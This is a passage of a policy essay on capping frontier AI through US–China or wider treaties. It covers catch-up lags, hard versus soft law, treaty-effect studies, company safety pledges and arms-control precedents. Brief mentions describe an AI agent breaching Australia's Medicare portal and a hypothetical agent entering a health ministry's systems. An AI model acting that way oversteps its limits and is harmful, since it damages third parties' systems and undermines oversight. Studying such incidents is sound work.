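Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer on their territory will train a model above a certain level of capability, and a third state's best developer is *L* months behind that level. If that developer keeps improving at the pace the leaders kept before they stopped, it will reach the cap after about *L* months. It can then build the most capable models in the world, because its government isn't bound by the agreement. The cap will last longer only if the third state joins or lacks the necessary chips.

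Epoch AI's estimates give an idea of how large *L* might be. On its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Any developer can build on an open-weight model, so four months is a sensible low estimate for a third state, though running someone else's model is much easier than training a better one.

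Direct evidence on middle powers is thinner. Mistral Medium 3, which France's Mistral AI released in May 2025, scores 134.9 on the index. An American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had reached 134.1 the previous October, so Mistral was at least six months behind. But the French model's margin of error is wide, and the low end would put it below the March 2023 version of GPT-4. One model from 2025 is also weak evidence about France today.

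Other measures suggest smaller gaps. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, "all but erased" the American lead, and cites the model's results on one type of coding test. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Japanese as well as Chinese models were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had expected. A percentage difference on a set of tests doesn't convert reliably into a lead in months, and a model can lead in one skill while lagging in others.

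A further difficulty is that Epoch's lags look backwards. They measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, separates this from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's best level. For a cap, the forward-looking gap is the one that counts. It equals the backward-looking gap multiplied by the ratio of the two speeds:

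time until the follower reaches the cap = *L* × (leaders' old pace ÷ follower's pace)

Epoch's open-weight gap is about 8 points on the index. If the leaders gained those points in four months, they gained 2 a month, and a follower gaining only 1 a month would need eight months. The table applies the same calculation to other lags, using the Chinese figures only as examples of a plausible size.

| Lag behind the cap | At the leaders' old pace | At half that pace | At a quarter of that pace |
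|---|---|---|---|
| **4 months** (open-weight average since January 2026) | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| **7 months** (Chinese average, 2023–2025) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| **14 months** (largest Chinese gap, 2023–2025) | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

Followers would probably slow down under a cap agreed by the United States and China. Some of their progress comes from imitating the leaders, and they would have nothing above the cap to imitate. They also have much less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a cap could also speed up a third state by pushing American and Chinese researchers, investors and chip suppliers to look for opportunities elsewhere.

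The leaders would also probably restart before anyone overtook them. If restarting large training runs took three months, they would want to begin three months before being overtaken, so a four-month lag would allow only one month of restraint. Each would worry that the other would restart first.

How fast a follower can move depends largely on chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports, citing an Epoch AI study of customs records, that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and that its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% by computing power. That leaves between 12% and 18% for all other countries, although the Chinese figure may cover a different period from the American ones.

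A share of that size matters because a single developer needs only a small fraction of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's company, had roughly 3% of it at the end of 2025. That year xAI released Grok 4, which scored slightly above OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index. The compute outside the United States and China could in principle equip four to six developers of xAI's size, but it is spread across dozens of countries and many owners, and most of it is used for other work.

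There is a strong case that this threat is mostly theoretical. No third state is close to training a frontier model, and few could pay for one. A developer that wanted to move abroad could copy its model onto a few disks, but it could not take its data centres, and Washington could forbid it to export the model or employ American staff overseas. The two powers could also block chip exports to any state that looked likely to break the cap.

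Refusing to supply chips only partly works. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, the basis for its figure of 3% of world compute. China, the main target of American export controls, may therefore have obtained about as much compute as a leading developer owned. A smaller state with less money and fewer trading companies would find this harder. Still, a cap that relied on denial alone would be at risk from any government determined enough to get round it, and it might be easier to offer that government terms on which it would join.

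### Agreements that depend on two leaders

The Geneva talks on AI lapsed when the US presidency changed, and Trump has tied the current understanding to his and Xi's remaining in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029. More members could make an agreement more durable because one leader's departure would not necessarily end it. A bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves, but a multilateral treaty normally stays in force for the remaining parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, this is normally true even if their number falls below the number required for the treaty to take effect.

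A treaty on frontier AI that survived without the United States would have lost most of the developers it was meant to limit. Even if twenty middle powers kept meeting and publishing reports, American companies could train whatever they liked. Legal force and domestic legislation may do more to make an agreement last than the number of countries in it. A president can abandon a political understanding by no longer mentioning it, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress.

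Wider membership helps, but it only softens the loss of a leading power. Other members can keep an agreement's staff, technical standards and inspection methods going through a hostile administration, so that a later one has something to rejoin. They can also discourage withdrawal, for instance by linking membership to trade.

### The claim to a say

The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) lists Albanese among the leaders backing the September call for control of frontier models. Three days after that call, he told the UN General Assembly that the UN's mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers" and should not be subcontracted to the world's richest companies (Global Issues, *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*, 2026). He was speaking about the UN in general and campaigning for a seat on the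 Security Council, but the Medicare breach had given him a recent example.

The underlying idea is that people who bear a risk should have some say in how large it may be. This is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects what the rules will contain. Two governments negotiating alone will tend to limit the dangers they pose to each other. They have less reason to care about an AI agent that gets into the computer systems of a third country's health ministry, or about how a small state without its own testing institute could judge a developer's assurances.

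Someone who prefers a bilateral deal can accept that Australians have a claim to protection and still deny that their government needs a vote. If two powers can reduce the danger to everyone by next year, making them wait for 190 signatures would harm the people the delay was meant to serve. Giving every government a seat also doesn't guarantee that every population has a say, since many governments aren't accountable to their people.

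This reply is strong when the choice is between a quick deal and no deal. It is much weaker against modest forms of participation, such as a right to receive incident reports, comment on a draft or send experts to a testing body, because none of these would delay an agreement for long. The moral claim is therefore strong enough to support consultation and notice, but that does not show that every state should have a veto.

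### The case for keeping it to two

The argument for a bilateral deal is that almost everything a limit on frontier AI has to cover is in the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the two countries as far ahead of everyone else. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch's database of notable models and finds that they account for nearly all estimated compute for training frontier models. On this view, adding thirty more members to a treaty would hardly increase its effect.

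Even counting two powers may overstate how widely frontier AI capability is spread. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's biggest AI data centre. If even China struggles to keep up, a middle power is unlikely to exceed a cap soon.

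Political scientists have long argued that cooperation gets harder as more parties are involved. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that each member of a large group gets only a small part of the benefit of its own effort, and so has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group does better, especially if one member gains so much that it would provide the whole benefit alone. Washington and Beijing each have an enormous stake in avoiding an AI catastrophe, so they might well act without waiting for anyone.

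Kenneth Oye applied the question to states in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). He argued that as the number of states grows, common interests become harder to identify, some state is more likely to defect, and a defector becomes harder to punish without hurting everyone else. The number of relationships to manage also rises, from one between two states to 190 among twenty.

Both arguments are reasons not to have a conference of 190 states write the first draft. But Olson's small group succeeds only if it can supply the benefit by itself, and the lag calculation suggests that two powers could do so only for a limited time. The problems Oye describes are also milder when most members only have to agree not to do something they aren't doing anyway. A promise from Portugal not to train a frontier model, for example, would be easy to obtain and check.

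A different objection is that spreading AI capability makes a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

- Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and it chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
- Its score is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, so caution slows a team down.
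- The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e* stands for enmity, or how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

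*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%, and with five teams it reaches 80%.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The first team to finish takes everything, the race happens once, and the teams cannot make enforceable agreements. All teams also draw their capabilities from the same range, which is unrealistic for countries as unequal as the United States and Portugal. In another version, where every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a third team a year behind would make no difference.

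More importantly, the model's risk depends on the number of racers, and a country can join a treaty without becoming one. A treaty that stops Japan from training above the cap removes a possible racer. The formula also gives some support to wider diplomacy. If three teams halve their enmity, their level of safety rises from one third to two thirds, which is higher than the level for two teams at full enmity. But the model is a strong argument against letting middle powers demand the chips and know-how to build frontier models as a condition of joining.

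Could middle powers demand much of anything? Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, an essay from July 2025, is doubtful. He considers three ways in which the great powers might run the AI race:

- If both treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with trusted partners, and a middle power will have to pick a patron.
- If both treat it as a product, a middle power will need enough income to buy it.
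- If Washington restricts its models while Beijing sells cheaply, a middle power will have to choose between costly access to the frontier and a cheaper place behind it.

A middle power's options depend on access to compute, model weights and advanced AI systems. "Middle powers control none of these resources," Leicht writes, so their access depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

Leicht writes about access and does not discuss treaties, but the argument implies that a government that needs American models to run its hospitals and defend its networks will hesitate to delay an agreement that Washington wants, or to press for one that Washington opposes. The signatories of the September call made no binding demands, which is fairly consistent with this.

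Leicht does allow middle powers some agency. They can look for useful positions in the supply chain, and a great power that pushes its partners too hard may drive them towards its rival. His working definition of a middle power, the G20 without the United States and China, leaves out Taiwan, which has the strongest position of all. The EU can also use its market, by setting conditions for selling to its 450 million people. Leicht's argument is persuasive for a middle power acting alone, but less so for a group that includes the EU, Japan, South Korea and a cooperative Taiwan, if such a group could agree on what it wanted.

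### Overlapping regional arrangements

Some researchers reject the choice between two powers and one universal treaty. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from the University of Cambridge, argue that regional bodies are already building AI governance of their own. They collected 327 documents from 2015 to 2024:

| Body | Documents |
|---|---|
| African Union | 99 |
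| ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | 85 |
| APEC | 72 |
| G20 | 71 |

A language model made a first pass at sorting the themes. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes further and mapped the links between them.

Turobov and colleagues found that all four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, climate policy and gender equality, but used different tools to address them. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union wants data that represent African populations. The researchers call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same goal. If they are right, countries can cooperate without first adopting one model of regulation, and a group like ASEAN can deal with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once without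 committing itself to any.

This is an attractive way to govern AI in general, and it is already happening, but it is much less convincing for frontier models. None of the ten themes is the control of dangerous capabilities, and two bodies can share a theme without either having accepted a duty. The study also puts these economies' combined share of world GDP at 62%, but that is APEC's figure, which includes the United States and China. The study's claim that building members' skills can replace sanctions may well hold for a ministry that wants to comply but lacks the staff, but it is less likely to hold for a developer that would rather not comply.

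Regional bodies could still be useful under a narrower agreement on frontier models. ASEAN or the African Union could run a shared testing institute, pass on incident reports to members too small to have their own contacts in Washington, or negotiate as a bloc with developers. The Medicare email sat unread for a day and a half even in a rich country with a well-funded cyber agency. In many poorer countries, a regional office might be the only one with staff able to act on such a warning.

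### Starting with two and widening

An obvious compromise is for the United States and China to draft an agreement and then invite other countries to join. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, although France never took its seat. The United States proposed a draft non-proliferation treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union proposed its own in September. The main obstacle was an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. In private talks in late 1966, the two governments found wording on the central duties that both could accept. On 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts, leaving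 the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

Other states then changed the text a good deal:

- The two powers had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Non-nuclear states got it moved into Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate on it in good faith.
- Mexico pressed successfully for stronger promises to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.
- The drafts of 1967 had unlimited duration. Italy and others objected, and the final text provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether to extend the treaty.
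- The article on inspections, once the two powers had filled it in, let states negotiate their arrangements as a group, which suited the members of Euratom, the European nuclear body.

The core duties, in Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, stayed as the United States and the Soviet Union had written them. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It has more members than almost any other arms treaty.

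Two rivals can write the core of an agreement and still leave room for others to improve it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states had leverage because the superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons but needed everyone else to forgo them, so non-nuclear states could ask for something in return. A cap on frontier AI would instead begin with the two leading powers limiting themselves. Middle powers would gain comparable leverage only once the leaders needed them to stay below the cap too, or needed their help with chips.

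Many of the states that mattered most to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they had the bomb or could build one, were the least willing to accept terms that two others had drafted. India thought the treaty discriminated in favour of states that already had the bomb, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel never joined either, and France and China waited until 1992. Other states could likewise reject an AI agreement if Washington and Beijing fixed the cap at a level that permanently preserved their own lead.

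The other difficulty is speed. The treaty took thirty months to go from identical drafts to entry into force, longer than all but one of the lags in the table above. If the two powers capped their own developers first and widened membership at the pace of the 1960s, a third state could reach the cap before their agreement bound anyone else. They would need to preserve their lead in the meantime, most likely by controlling chip exports, so they would want the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea involved from the first draft.

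## Whether binding rules change behaviour more than voluntary ones

Almost every AI agreement since 2023 is a political commitment. Turning one into a treaty could take years, which is worthwhile only if states and companies would then behave differently. There are good theoretical reasons to think they would, but the largest statistical study found that most kinds of treaty had no measurable effect, and states tend to sign treaties they already mean to keep. AI companies have kept only some of their voluntary promises, though that alone doesn't show a law would have worked better.

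### What legal force adds

Lawyers call binding rules "hard law" and non-binding ones "soft law", but many agreements are a mixture. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use a scale devised by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, which has three parts:

- **Obligation:** whether the text creates a legal duty.
- **Precision:** how little room the wording leaves for interpretation.
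- **Delegation:** whether a third party, such as a court, can interpret and apply the rules.

A treaty that obliged its members to "promote safe AI" and let each decide what that meant would be legally binding but would require little specific action. A precise, non-binding political commitment might well change their behaviour more.

Legal force works most directly through domestic law. States often have to pass statutes to carry out a treaty, and regulators, courts and opposition politicians can then use those statutes against a government that wants to back out. A legislature can also use the treaty text itself to resist. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a looser reading that would have allowed it to test defences in space. Senator Sam Nunn and others objected that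 the Senate had approved the stricter reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. Nunn and his allies would have had a much weaker case if the limit had been only a president's promise.

Breaking a treaty should also damage a government's reputation more than breaking a political promise, because the government told others it was serious by choosing the binding form. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who considers this the main reason states comply. But a state can have different reputations in different fields, so a government that walks out of a climate agreement may still find partners for a trade deal.

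A treaty can also let its members take complaints about each other to court, if they agree to a clause allowing it. An AI treaty would need such a clause because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

Even without a court, an injured state can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that are allowed, within limits, to make another state stop a breach. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States called the suspension invalid and responded by withholding data and notifications the treaty required. Russia didn't let the inspectors back in. If the exchange of data had been voluntary, the United States could have stopped it without any legal justification, so suspending duties under the same treaty only restores a freedom that the treaty took away. Countermeasures are more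 useful when a state can suspend its duties under another agreement that the violator cares about.

Treaties can also outlast the governments that made them. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, under seven American presidents. The seventh, George W. Bush, ended it without a vote in Congress, but the treaty required him to announce the decision and wait six months. The Geneva talks on AI lapsed with no announcement or notice period.

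### The advantages of soft law

Soft law is quicker to agree because governments risk less by accepting it. Shaffer and Pollack note that states bargain hard and at length over duties that will bind them. Governments also often need a parliament's approval for a treaty, while ministers can issue a joint statement within a day.

Another advantage of voluntary rules is that a government that doesn't have to worry about enforcement may promise more than it would in a treaty, and admit more when something goes wrong. If OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal had put the United States in violation of a treaty, American officials would have had a reason to have lawyers check every sentence of their warning to Australia before sending it. A binding duty to report incidents could reduce this problem by protecting prompt reports from later legal claims.

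Soft law is also easier to revise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute wouldn't stop models from improving, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. A strict cap could therefore be loose two years later, and if the number were in the body of a treaty, every revision might need new ratifications.

Companies can also join non-binding agreements directly, as they did with the Paris Call. A treaty on frontier AI would depend mainly on two governments, one that opposes global rules and one that has not offered to limit its own developers.

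Many governments hope that a non-binding political text will later become a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack find that hard and soft law reinforce each other in this way mainly when powerful states agree on what they want. When those states disagree, they use new agreements to undermine old ones. The United States and the European Union did this over genetically modified food, each promoting its position in the international body that suited it best. If Washington and Beijing each sponsored a set of AI principles, the two texts might make a common treaty harder to reach.

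### The largest study of whether treaties work

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed research on the effects of treaties in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier described the method in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

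The studies measured different things, from child labour to trade flows, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This makes the results comparable, but it is a better measure of how clearly an effect stands out from chance than of how large the effect is. A small effect can have a high Z-statistic if the study had a lot of data.

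Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

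The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to improve results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, Poirier told Nautilus. This is probably because trading partners can retaliate even if the treaty doesn't provide for it, and because exporters in each country lobby their own government to comply.

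On this evidence, an AI treaty that relied only on published reports would be unlikely to change behaviour. A treaty that made access to chips or markets depend on compliance would have a better chance, because it would have an enforcement mechanism and would resemble a trade treaty.

The findings are less helpful for choosing between a treaty and a political commitment. The underlying studies compare treaty members with non-members, or the same states before and after joining, rather than a treaty with a voluntary promise on the same subject. The team also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations, and the contact and publicity they bring, may matter more than the legal duty. If so, a well-publicised political commitment might achieve much of the same effect.

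The review also found that treaties from smaller negotiating forums did better, and Poirier put the most effective size at fewer than about five countries. But small groups often consist of states that already agree with each other. The review left out treaties between only two countries, so it can't show whether a bilateral treaty would do better still.

### Why compliance is weak evidence

A high rate of compliance doesn't show that a treaty changed anything, because states choose which treaties to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studies this problem, known as selection bias, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year.

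States that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in 26% of their observations, and the others in 76%. Most of the change came before states signed, so this gap probably overstates the treaty's effect. The share with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. After von Stein controlled for economic and political conditions, states in those four years behaved no differently from states that had already signed. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so a signature partly confirmed what they had already done.

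Some causes of signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, can't be observed directly. Von Stein built a statistical model that allowed for them and concluded that the legal duty had little effect of its own. Beth Simmons, whose earlier work had found a large effect, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that even if willing states are the ones that sign a treaty, it can still constrain them afterwards. They also questioned von Stein's statistical assumptions and found that selection bias explained little of the gap between her results and Simmons's.

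The fall in restrictions before signing could also mean that governments removed them in order to qualify. If so, the treaty changed their behaviour before it bound them. An AI treaty could work in the same way by requiring a state to have a licensing law and a testing institute before it joined.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that states also choose easy treaties. They compare a treaty to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, because it has switched to simpler music. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more punishment it takes to prevent that.

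A simple inequality captures this. Suppose that a state gains *G* by cheating once and then loses *L* in each of *T* periods of punishment. It values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Cheating doesn't pay if

*G* ≤ *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor, δ, at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then deter any gain from cheating up to 1.85 times *L*, the loss from each period of punishment, and permanent punishment deters gains up to 19 times *L*. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

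This would make a strict limit on frontier AI hard to sustain. A secret training run might bring a very large gain, and a state that got far enough ahead might be impossible to punish later. If each side thought it had only an even chance of still being able to punish the other in the next period, δ would fall to about 0.5, and even permanent punishment would deter only a gain no larger than *L*. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military operations probably needs hardly any enforcement, since neither government seems to want a machine to start a war. Perfect compliance with it would therefore be little evidence of whether either side would keep a cap on training.

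Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best-known defenders of the opposite view, argued that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected changes, and that help and openness work better than punishment. This is plausible for a middle power whose regulator has only a few technical staff, but less so for a government that hopes to overtake its rival.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

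In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them the following year. The commitments included having testers attack models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one.

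The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and some of the signatories hardly train models. But Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the public couldn't tell a company that quietly kept its promise from one that ignored it.

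At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework in which they would set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. More companies joined the commitments after the summit. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, and lists six signatories that had not published one.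 Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document by a fixed date, which may be why most companies eventually published one. It is much harder to know in advance whether a company would refuse to build a profitable model.

Later scorecards cover safety more broadly. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the Future of Life Institute's grades for eight companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the institute graded nine companies in July 2026, and none got better than a C+. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

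The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its lowest grades for "existential safety", which includes preparations for losing control of a model. The best grade in that category was a D+, and six companies got an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, mostly from public documents. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and four companies didn't answer its survey, so the exact grades deserve some caution. The ranking is still informative because the reviewers judged every company on the same 37 indicators.

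Anthropic's record shows how a voluntary promise can fail even at a company that takes safety relatively seriously. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This broke no law and needed no government's agreement. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that carry on, so the promise was bound to become hardest to keep when it was most needed. Unlike a second voluntary promise from Anthropic, a binding rule that covered all the leading developers would remove much of that pressure.

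The US government has nonetheless continued with voluntary arrangements. At a meeting that Trump convened in September 2026, company executives signed an agreement that relies mostly on the companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

This evidence doesn't prove that companies would have obeyed a law. The six highest scorers on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They might have done the same things without any promise, so selection bias affects the evidence on companies as well as states. The records do show that a promise without a deadline, a clear test or an outside check lets a company decide for itself whether it has complied.

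### Arms limits with two parties and with five

Arms treaties are the closest precedent for a cap on frontier AI, because they made rivals give up something that each wanted.

| Treaty | Parties | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty**, signed 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all five two years later |
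| **ABM Treaty**, signed 1972 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Number of missile-defence sites and interceptors | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| **INF Treaty**, signed 1987 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian breach |
| **New START**, signed 2010 | United States, Russia | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

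The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest case of a binding limit that changed behaviour. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, most of them Soviet, while the other side's inspectors watched. Many of the missiles were new, so the governments weren't just getting rid of old ones. However, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms probably did more to make the treaty possible than its binding status did.

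The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was legally binding, but that didn't keep Russia in compliance once its interests changed. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile, and spent five years trying to bring it back into compliance before withdrawing. Russia deployed the missile during that time. The United States had no equivalent while it remained in the treaty, but it tested a missile of the banned range within three weeks of leaving.

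The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down. The treaty gave Washington a specific rule to point to, but it took a change of leadership in Moscow to get the radar removed.

New START comes close to testing whether legal form itself matters, because Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits even after it stopped accepting the legal duties. It suspended the treaty in February 2023, accusing the United States of breaking it. The State Department later couldn't confirm that Russia had remained below the warhead limit throughout 2024, although it saw no sign of a large breach. Both sides may have roughly kept to the limits because neither wanted an expensive build-up, but the inspections, which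 depended on the treaty, stopped.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Moscow had offered informal limits, but these would have lacked the treaty's inspection rights, which the two sides would have had to renegotiate.

The naval treaty had more parties, and they were less equal. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of the American figure and resented getting 60%.

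Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers scrapped warships and cancelled others under construction, which they would probably not all have done unilaterally. They also began competing to build cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers to put more effort into algorithms.

Any one of the naval treaty's five parties could end the whole agreement by giving notice, Finke notes. Having five members therefore didn't make it more durable. Most modern multilateral treaties continue when a member leaves, but the naval powers did not want to stay limited while a major rival was free to build.

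### The argument for signing nothing with China

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, used the naval treaty as a warning shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but opposes any formal limit, arguing that limits hurt whichever party honours them. A rival can leave openly and build without restraint, as Japan did, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The institute thinks AI is especially vulnerable to both because outsiders can't tell a lawful research programme from an unlawful one.

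The naval case supports this only in part. Japan had to give two years' notice, and the limits ended for everyone at the same time. The United States began building the battleship *North Carolina* in October 1937, a week before Japan began the *Yamato*. Congress had also held the American navy back more than the treaty had. It hadn't paid for all the ships that the naval treaties allowed, and it didn't authorise building up to the limits until 1934.

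Still, R Street has a point about habits and designs. The Americans, British and French signed a weaker naval treaty in 1936, and the designers of the *North Carolina* worked to its limit of 35,000 tons. Japan, which did not sign, built the *Yamato* at over 60,000 tons. An American developer that had spent five years under a cap might likewise have lost the people and equipment needed for a very large training run.

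The biological weapons case is better evidence that countries can hide cheating under a treaty without inspections than that the treaty restrained countries that complied. The Soviet Union built a vast secret programme without having to withdraw from the convention, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation only in 1992. The United States would have been without these weapons anyway, because President Nixon had ended its offensive programme in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature.

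The voluntary norms that R Street recommends instead have the same weakness. If the United States kept a voluntary limit that China secretly broke, it would fall behind just as it would under a treaty. The danger comes from accepting a limit that nobody can check. A binding agreement adds to that danger only if one side would find it harder to leave than the other. That side could well be the United States, where Congress, courts and the press can hold a president to a binding text. A short notice period and a right to suspend the limits after a breach would reduce that difference.

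The argument is therefore strong against a secretive, unverifiable cap but weak against duties that leave a country little worse off if the other side cheats, such as reporting incidents or keeping a crisis line open. R Street's own model for talks with China is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in June 1963 by signing a memorandum of understanding. The United States then published the memorandum in its official treaty series.

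## Treaties that would bind states

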